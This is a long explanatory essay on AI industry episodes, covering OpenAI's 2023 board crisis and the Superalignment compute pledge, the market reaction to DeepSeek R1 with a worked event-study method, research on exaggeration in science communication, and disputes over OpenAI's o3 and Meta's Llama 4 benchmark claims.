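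Zilis testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about launching on that scale without telling the directors. She was a close ally of Musk and the mother of four of his children, and OpenAI's lawyers showed that some of her answers had changed since her deposition. Her account does, however, agree with Toner's on this point.

In Altman's defence, nobody at OpenAI thought the launch would be massive. Agarwal told Heaven that the team hadn't considered ChatGPT "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same kinds of unwanted answers. OpenAI had also asked outside groups to try to break the model. A chief executive might reasonably not tell directors about a small free preview of an existing model. It is harder to defend leaving them to follow events on social media after the preview had become the company's main business, and Toner said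 the board continued to be left uninformed.

Toner's later examples are more serious because they concern safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without that board's approval. In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it didn't need one. Ilya Sutskever wrote in memos to the directors that Altman gave the same assurance to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and cited the company's top lawyer. The lawyer told her he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI spokesperson has since called the matter "not a big deal".

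### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that used the theory of costly signals to examine how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. Anthropic had delayed its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, and the three treated the lost head start as a sign that Anthropic was serious about safety. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have encouraged elsewhere. They also thought OpenAI's long published account of GPT-4's risks had done little to signal caution to the wider public, partly because ChatGPT had drawn so much more attention.

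The delay was weaker evidence than the paper suggested, for the same reason as Anthropic's later decision to withhold Mythos Preview. But Altman objected to who had written the paper and when. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and he told Toner he was concerned about the content. His concern was reasonable, because investigators could take a director's criticism as an admission. Toner could answer that she sat on the board of a charity with a duty to the public, and that writing about AI policy was her job.

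Altman's next move damaged him more. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that he misled a fellow board member by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed. Toner said in 2024 that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him when this happened. The paper therefore didn't start the crisis, but Altman's reaction to it gave the directors a new example of the behaviour that worried them.

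### Altman's removal and return

On Friday, November 17, 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, voted 4–0 as the board to dismiss Altman. In a report requested by the other directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Publicly, the board said only that Altman hadn't been "consistently candid", and it told investors little more. Nadella testified that he couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors and called the affair "amateur city", as Courthouse News reported.

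Altman's removal came at a bad time for the staff, because Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, nearly three times January's. Within hours Thrive put the purchase on hold and indicated that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Greg Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to reinstate Altman.

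The share sale gave employees a strong reason to sign, but it doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. Murati had supplied material for Sutskever's report, and she testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board hadn't followed a process people could trust. Sutskever also changed his mind. He told the court that he feared the instability would destroy the company, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary".

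ChatGPT's success had made Altman harder to fire. In November 2022 the directors could have dismissed him without disrupting a pending share sale or upsetting a $13 billion investor and millions of users. A year later the directors had more reason to supervise the company closely, but investors and staff could threaten to leave if they fired him, which made their strongest legal power almost unusable.

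Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the new board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, helped to choose the directors. Nadella had opposed two other candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and OpenAI later appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, GeekWire reported. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it.

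### Altman's account and the outside review

Altman denies that he was dishonest. At the trial, he attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He said he doubted that candour was the full reason, and pointed out that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning" (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). He said he had been angry and hurt, and had returned only on certain conditions, including that the old board leave. In a January 2025 blog post, he had called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

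The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for the new board and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports that the lawyers criticized the directors for acting "abruptly" and without letting him respond.

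These findings partly support both sides. The directors said there had been a loss of trust, and the review didn't find that they had invented it. But the public can't examine the evidence, because WilmerHale gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally. Taylor said this made a formal written report unnecessary. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the affair was the failure to tell the public what had really happened.

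The trial filled some of that gap. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all questioned Altman's honesty under oath, and McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on his behaviour. Their agreement is unlikely to reflect only a personal grudge, although three of them had helped remove him and had reason to justify it. The jury never weighed their evidence against his, because it found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

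### The Q* letter

On November 22, 2023, just after Altman's return, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before his firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed sources described the letter as one of several reasons for the dismissal. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve math problems at the level of a schoolchild. That ability was modest, but people at OpenAI were said to be excited about how it might improve with more compute.

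If the Reuters report was right, a private briefing about a research result contributed to Altman's firing as chief executive. But Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and its presumed writers didn't respond to questions. Reuters said that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and a letter in a message to staff. The company said the message had only told employees what the press was about to report, without confirming any of it. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more.

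Q* seems to have been real. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and the work led to o1, a model released that September that was much better at mathematics because it reasoned at length before answering. The letter may have existed too, but there is little reason to think it decided the vote. Nobody has confirmed what it said or who wrote it, or shown that it influenced any votes. Sutskever was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, so at least one of the four people who voted would have known about an important discovery without a letter. WilmerHale's findings and the directors' sworn explanations also point to trust and honesty as the reasons for the vote.

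### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge helped attract and keep researchers who worried about safety.

Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount, citing six anonymous sources. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips, even though the team's total use was far below 20%. The team published one substantial paper, on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

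One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough compute by July 2023 to supply 100 units a year. The 20% could have meant 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth year. Four people who worked on or with the team later put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. That is far too little for the first reading, and it fits the second only if OpenAI's total had grown to at least 250 units a year, since 2% of 250 is 5. It does fit the third, in which case OpenAI closed the team long before most of the compute was due.

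Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage had worsened after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth said there had been trouble from the start. Both accounts can be true, but the second makes it unlikely that the crisis was the only reason OpenAI broke its promise.

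OpenAI described the pledge differently when US senators asked about it that summer, saying it had committed at least 20% to AI safety over several years across the whole company, not to one team. In the original announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which gives this description some support. But OpenAI also called the Superalignment team its main research bet on the problem, and a definition that covers all safety work could include testing the company needed to do anyway before selling a product.

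The promises van Lente described became requirements because funders and partners expected results and could complain when they didn't get them. The researchers who had relied on OpenAI's pledge had no contract, no agreed way to measure whether it was kept and, after November 2023, no ally on the board. OpenAI has published no figures that would let outsiders check whether it is keeping its own version of the pledge, which runs until July 2027.

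## DeepSeek R1 and the measurement of market reactions

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science and that anyone could download. On January 27, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. In the earlier cases, OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so the evidence came from emails, testimony and the dates of deals. Nvidia's shares trade throughout the day, so economists can use an event study to measure how their price responds to news.

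### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek had published the cost figure that alarmed investors a month earlier, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (late December 2024), which described an earlier general-purpose model. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. The figure can't include salaries either, since it is just chip-hours times a price.

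Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares DeepSeek's computing cost with Stanford University's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The comparison is fairly even because all three figures cover only computing, but DeepSeek reported its own costs, which analysts later doubted.

DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base version further. In the first experiment, the model attempted mathematics and programming problems many times, and training rewarded the attempts that ended in a correct answer. The model saw no worked solutions, yet its accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added more training stages to make the model's writing readable.

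DeepSeek gave a cost for this work only in a later version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The work took 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rate, which brings the total for both models to about $5.9 million, excluding preliminary experiments on a smaller model. When Nature published the paper in September 2025, the subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost of making R1 as $300,000, which leaves out about 95% of the two models' chip time.

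OpenAI raised a different objection on January 29, when it suggested that DeepSeek might have trained its models on output from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek's figure would omit an expense OpenAI had paid. DeepSeek later said that R1's success didn't depend on rivals' output.

Besides the training run that succeeds, a lab needs many chips for experiments and for serving users. R1's selling price was therefore better evidence of demand for chips than its training cost. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about a 27th of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview. Other companies could check whether R1 could be served that cheaply by running it on rented chips.

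### The week between the release and the fall

Machine-learning researchers noticed R1 immediately. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social network posts, puts the peak of public attention a week later, on Monday, January 27. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, from $142.62 at Friday's close (Athrappully, 2025) to about $118. NBC DFW reported that Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which build or run data centres with Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7%.

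R1 didn't change during that week. Taboga attributes the delay to the time adoption figures and outside analyses took to circulate. Some of this was new evidence, since an independent test of a model is stronger evidence than its maker's own scores. But V3's training cost had been public for a month, and an app ranking is a better measure of popularity than of efficiency. Publicity probably explains much of the timing of the fall, even if its size depended on what investors then learned about the technology.

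### How US companies responded

Sam Altman called R1 impressive on the day of the fall and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days later OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes as a response to DeepSeek. But OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so the release was on schedule.

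Two other changes at OpenAI are easier to connect with R1. R1 showed users its full reasoning, while OpenAI had kept its models' reasoning mostly hidden. In early February OpenAI began showing more of it. On January 31 Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he said that changing this wasn't its highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released downloadable language models called gpt-oss.

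The large technology companies defended their spending. Microsoft kept to its plan to spend about $80 billion on data centres in the year to June 2025. On January 24, after R1's release but before the sell-off, Meta had announced spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, and it confirmed the plan five days later. In early February Alphabet announced $75 billion for the year and Amazon about $100 billion. Satya Nadella argued that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper, an effect called the Jevons paradox after the economist who described it for coal.

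Demand did grow after R1's release. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew almost fortyfold. AI also became much more capable over those 18 months, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth came from lower prices.

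### DeepSeek since R1

DeepSeek took no outside funding until June 2026, almost 17 months after R1. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of that money himself. A second round, whose target DeepSeek raised twice, followed in October, according to *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reports that the second round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), 27% of it from state investors, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion). DeepSeek's sales were running at about $1 billion a year, according to *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资* (宋, 2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

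Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants the money for training, computing power and hiring, and that it is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that by November 20, registration records listed Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. R1 had made DeepSeek famous, which must have helped it attract investors, but in 2026 they could also consider its newer models and sales.

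### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

$$AR_{it}=R_{it}-(\alpha_i+\beta_i R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market. Alpha ($\alpha_i$) is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. Beta ($\beta_i$) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. Researchers estimate alpha and beta from an earlier period, often about a year of trading that ends some weeks before the event, so that rumours don't affect the estimates. For an event that lasts several days, they add up the daily abnormal returns.

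On January 27 Nvidia fell 17.0% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5%. If alpha is zero and beta is 2, the market's fall would normally have taken Nvidia down 3%, which leaves an abnormal return of

$$-17.0\%-(2\times-1.5\%)=-14.0\%$$

Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion, so the abnormal part of its loss was roughly $490 billion. The choice of beta hardly matters here because the market moved so little. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), a study of how shares respond to company filings, uses a simpler method that subtracts the market's return from the share's return. For Nvidia, that method gives an abnormal return of −15.5%.

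The next step is to check whether the abnormal return is larger than the share's usual unexplained movements. If these have a standard deviation of 2.5% a day, a 14% fall is more than five times as large and is unlikely to be due to chance. Most AI announcements move prices far less. Over five days, the standard deviation grows to about 5.6% (2.5% times the square root of five), which would hide a 1% effect on a single company. Averaging over 29 independent announcements reduces it to about 1%, so an effect of 2% starts to become detectable. This is why most studies pool many announcements or many companies.

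### What can spoil the estimate

An event study needs the date on which investors learned the news, and several dates are possible for R1. Nvidia's shares rose about 3.6% between the last close before the release and January 24, while the S&P 500 rose about 1.7%. With a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return for those four trading days is almost zero, so a study of the release week would have found almost no effect on Nvidia. A study starting on January 27 would find a huge effect, but researchers would be choosing that date because they had already seen the shares fall. Taboga admits that the boundaries of his windows are somewhat arbitrary.

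Leaks cause a similar problem, because prices may adjust before the official date. The December report on V3 had disclosed V3's low training cost and mentioned an R1 series. Any investor who understood the report could have sold Nvidia shares weeks before R1 came out.

Other news can also move the price. R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and the next day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. Stargate was likely to raise demand for chips, so it may have hidden some of R1's effect during the first week. Companies were also reporting earnings. A one-day window avoids most of this other news, but it misses slower reactions and corrections. For example, Nvidia recovered about two fifths of its loss the next day.

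The formula also assumes that the event didn't move the market. Nvidia made up roughly 6.5% of the S&P 500, so its 17% fall alone took about 1.1 percentage points off the index, most of the day's 1.5% decline. The other companies fell by about 0.4% on average. If that smaller fall is a better estimate of how the market would have moved without R1, Nvidia's abnormal return is closer to −16% than −14%. Comparing Nvidia with other chip companies would make the error much worse. The main US semiconductor index fell 9.1% that day, and subtracting this would shrink Nvidia's abnormal return to −7.9%, even though the DeepSeek news caused much of the index's fall.

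A fall in the whole market also doesn't show what investors thought the news meant. When the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the S&P 500 again lost 1.5%, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. Two rival Chinese labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as a sign that AI needed fewer chips. He thinks they saw Kimi K3, which cost about half as much as the leading US models, as one more strong competitor. His explanation fits the pattern of losses, but he did not adjust for the overall market, and he warns that when Kimi K3 was released, chip stocks were already falling and the US conflict with Iran was escalating.

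### Studies of AI announcements and prices

Three recent studies go beyond single days and companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used OpenRouter's records to find companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows, and compared them with those least sensitive to AI use around the release of new models. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025, preliminary) looked at companies that might use DeepSeek's models, and measured their interest in generative AI by how often it came up on their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) studied interest rates on US government bonds, which partly reflect investors' expectations for the whole economy.

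| Study | Announcements | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borri and colleagues | 29 releases by leading labs | 5 days | The most AI-sensitive companies gained 1.7% relative to the least sensitive, or 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences on returns |
| Zhao | DeepSeek R1 | January 21 to 28, 2025 | Companies that had discussed generative AI gained 1.2% relative to others; AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% |
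| Björkegren | 47 releases, 23 of them open | 15 trading days either side | Long-term bond yields fell about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose about as much around open ones |

Zhao's result suggests that R1 helped some companies while it hurt Nvidia. The 1.2% gain was worth about $200 billion to the 733 companies in the high-interest group. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which should benefit most from a cheap model they can run on their own machines. Zhao repeated the analysis with companies that had talked about tariffs and found no effect, which makes the new government's trade policy a less likely explanation.

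Borri and colleagues' adjusted figure is significant only at the 10% level, so a gap at least this large would appear up to one time in ten even if model releases had no effect. They also found that AI-sensitive companies outperformed in weeks without a major release, so announcements explain only part of the gains. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang found a larger effect in an earlier study. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose employees' work was most exposed to generative AI gained about 5% relative to the least exposed.

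Björkegren was responding to a puzzling 2025 result from Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that bond yields fell around the releases of mostly closed models. Added together, the falls from 2023 and 2024 implied that AI had pushed long-term yields down by 1.5 percentage points, a very large effect when yields averaged around 4.25%. When Björkegren included open models, the total was close to zero.

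It isn't obvious why investors should react in opposite ways to similar technology, and the result may come from the method. Each window includes 15 trading days on either side of a release, or 31 in all, so the 47 windows add up to about twice as many trading days as the sample period contained, and many of them overlap. Björkegren's main calculation allows for these overlaps, but it still assumes that labs choose release dates without regard to anything else that affects bond yields. He also looked at technology shares, but the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

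### Alphabet's fall after the Bard demonstration

Alphabet's shares fell about 7.7%, or roughly $100 billion in market value, on February 8, 2023, the day Reuters reported the telescope error in Google's advertisement for Bard. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% that day, so with an assumed beta of 1.1, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −6.5%.

The error was only part of the news, though many accounts call it a $100 billion mistake. On the same day, Google held an event in Paris that disappointed investors who wanted details about Bard. Microsoft had presented its new version of Bing the day before, which gave investors reason to worry about Google's search business. The error may have mattered because it seemed to confirm that Google had rushed, but an event study can't separate its effect from the effects of the Paris event and Microsoft's presentation.

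### What moves investment in private companies

Private companies have no daily share price, so researchers look at whether they raise money and at what valuation. Patents are the best-studied signal, in the sense of Spence's signaling theory. David Hsu and Rosemarie Ziedonis examined 370 semiconductor start-ups and found that those with twice as many patent applications had valuations about 28% higher. But this may be because better companies file more patents.

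Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist (2020) avoided this problem in *What Is a Patent Worth?*. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners approve many more than others, so start-ups with similar inventions can get different results by luck. Getting a first patent raised a start-up's chance of receiving venture capital over the next three years by roughly half. But a patent also gives its owner legal protection, so not all of this increase comes from what investors learn from the patent. Research papers are harder to study this way because start-ups choose what to publish and when.

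Antonina Petkova, Violina Rindova and Anil Gupta (2013) studied press coverage of young technology companies in *No News Is Bad News*. Companies that got more attention from specialist industry publications tended to raise more venture funding, but attention from the general press showed no such link. Journalists may choose to cover companies that investors already like, so this is weaker evidence than the patent study.

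In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), which has the cleanest design, Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws emailed roughly 4,500 investors about 21 start-ups and randomly varied which facts each email showed. Investors were more likely to click for details when the email showed a strong founding team, but sales or user growth and the names of existing investors made no clear difference. However, the experiment measured clicks rather than investments, and the start-ups were small and looking for their first money. A fund considering investing billions of dollars in an AI lab can ask for accounts and test the models, so a press report should matter less to it.

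### Exaggeration in press releases and papers

Researchers have measured exaggeration most carefully in health science. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

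| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration, then, was already in the press releases before reporters became involved. But some findings may have tempted both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, which would make the releases look more influential than they were. The measure also misses exaggeration in the papers. Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage, and in a later randomised trial with nine British press offices, Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2019) found no sign that more careful wording reduced coverage. If the same is true of AI, labs could describe their results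 more cautiously without losing much attention. But AI labs also have customers and investors to impress, while university press offices write mostly for reporters.

Promotional language has spread in research papers too. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, searched the abstracts of 17 million papers published from 2000 to 2024 for 139 words such as "novel", "robust" and "promising". These words became more common in all 23 fields, and the increase sped up in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Computer science, which had trailed business for most of the period, now uses them most.

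In the four fields the researchers examined more closely, papers with the most signs of AI-written text had about 30% more promotional words than those with the fewest. AI tools may add such words, or authors who like to promote their work may be quicker to use the tools. The two measures also aren't fully independent, because the researchers' list of words typical of AI includes the promotional word "groundbreaking". Counting words can't show whether a claim is false, since some methods really are novel. A paper can also mislead without using any of the 139 words, for example by reporting only the best of many attempts.

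## Disputed benchmark claims: OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Its scores should be easier to check than a stage demonstration, because other people can run the same test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced record scores for a reasoning model called o3, and in April 2025 Meta announced a very high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick. Outsiders who tested the public versions got much lower results. OpenAI suffered little visible harm from this, but within three months Meta had put new people in charge of its AI work.

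### The o3 preview

OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024. According to Willison's live notes, it invited researchers to test the model's safety starting that day. It didn't release o3 to the public until April 16, 2025.

One of o3's main scores came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored only 5%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 unpublished tasks at two settings that OpenAI chose. o3 solved 75.7% of the tasks with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the failure rate.

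ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the number of samples and an estimated cost, which makes the scores much easier to interpret than a best result picked from an unknown number of attempts. At prices OpenAI later set for a similar model, the larger run would have cost $456,000, or $4,560 per task, compared with the about $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

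ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since the tasks are meant for training, but ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without it and couldn't tell how much difference it made. ARC Prize still called the result a "genuine breakthrough", though it said o3 was not artificial general intelligence. That verdict was a little generous, since ARC Prize reported in the same post that a combination of cheap programs from a public competition could score 81% on another hidden set of its puzzles. ARC Prize was also planning to design future benchmarks with OpenAI.

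### Who owned the mathematics test

OpenAI's other striking score was on FrontierMath, a set of problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for o3, when the previous best was 2%.

On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the FrontierMath benchmark. A contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who had worked on the problems didn't know about this support. More than 60 mathematicians were involved, according to the post as reported by The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

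Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so OpenAI's secrecy explains only part of the failure to disclose its funding.

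OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and nothing in these terms shows that it broke the agreement. A lab can still benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores highest on it. The 50 reserved problems would have been a good check on this, but Epoch AI was still finalising them after the December announcement.

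### Tests of the released o3

Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported that Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 two days after its release and found that it solved about 10% of FrontierMath. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% it claimed came from "aggressive test-time compute" settings, which use a great deal of computing power to answer each question. It later said that it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks more closely.

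Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more compute, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI used. The different problem sets can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, the model would have scored only 16% on those.

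The ARC-AGI scores fell too. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 solved 41% of the tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Those tasks were probably the easier ones, and ARC Prize warned against using the 82% figure. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had shown in December, and that customers couldn't buy as much compute per question as the preview had used.

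There is no good reason to think OpenAI invented the December scores, at least on ARC-AGI, where an outside group ran the test. The scores came from a research version run at enormous expense. But OpenAI also used the name o3 for the version it released in April, and a customer who remembered 87.5% would have expected far too much of it.

Newer models have since passed all these scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists current records of 99% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 96% on a harder second set, where the released o3 scored below 3%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main FrontierMath set. That isn't exactly comparable with o3's 25%, because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

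Test conditions still matter as much as they did for o3. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 99.99% on the third version of ARC-AGI. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), ARC Prize got 99.9% when it gave the model a particularly powerful set of tools, but 63% with its standard set. OpenAI also kept changing figures after publishing them. It first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, then at 78%, and then at 83%. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

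Most published scores are more reliable than the disputed ones. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most of its results closely matched the labs'. GPQA is easier to standardize than a test in which models can use tools or make a thousand attempts.

### OpenAI's funding in early 2025

Two large announcements followed the o3 preview. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX announced the Stargate data centre plan. On March 31, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion, up from $157 billion the previous October.

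The preview gave investors an argument for both deals, since o3's scores rose when OpenAI used more compute on each question. But neither announcement mentioned o3, and OpenAI's statement about the March round emphasised the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week. The data centre plans also predated the preview. Construction at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024. On December 16, four days before the preview, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had promised to invest $100 billion in the United States.

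OpenAI may have told Son about o3 privately before then, which could have influenced him more than the public event did. The dates don't establish whether this happened, but they do show that investors agreed to the $300 billion valuation after the dispute over FrontierMath's funding and before anyone had tested the released model.

### Llama 4's place on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) also described Behemoth, a much larger model still in training, and claimed that it beat leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on several science and mathematics tests.

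For Maverick, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, the ranking also known as Chatbot Arena, which placed it second. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from paired contests. On the scale LMArena uses, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

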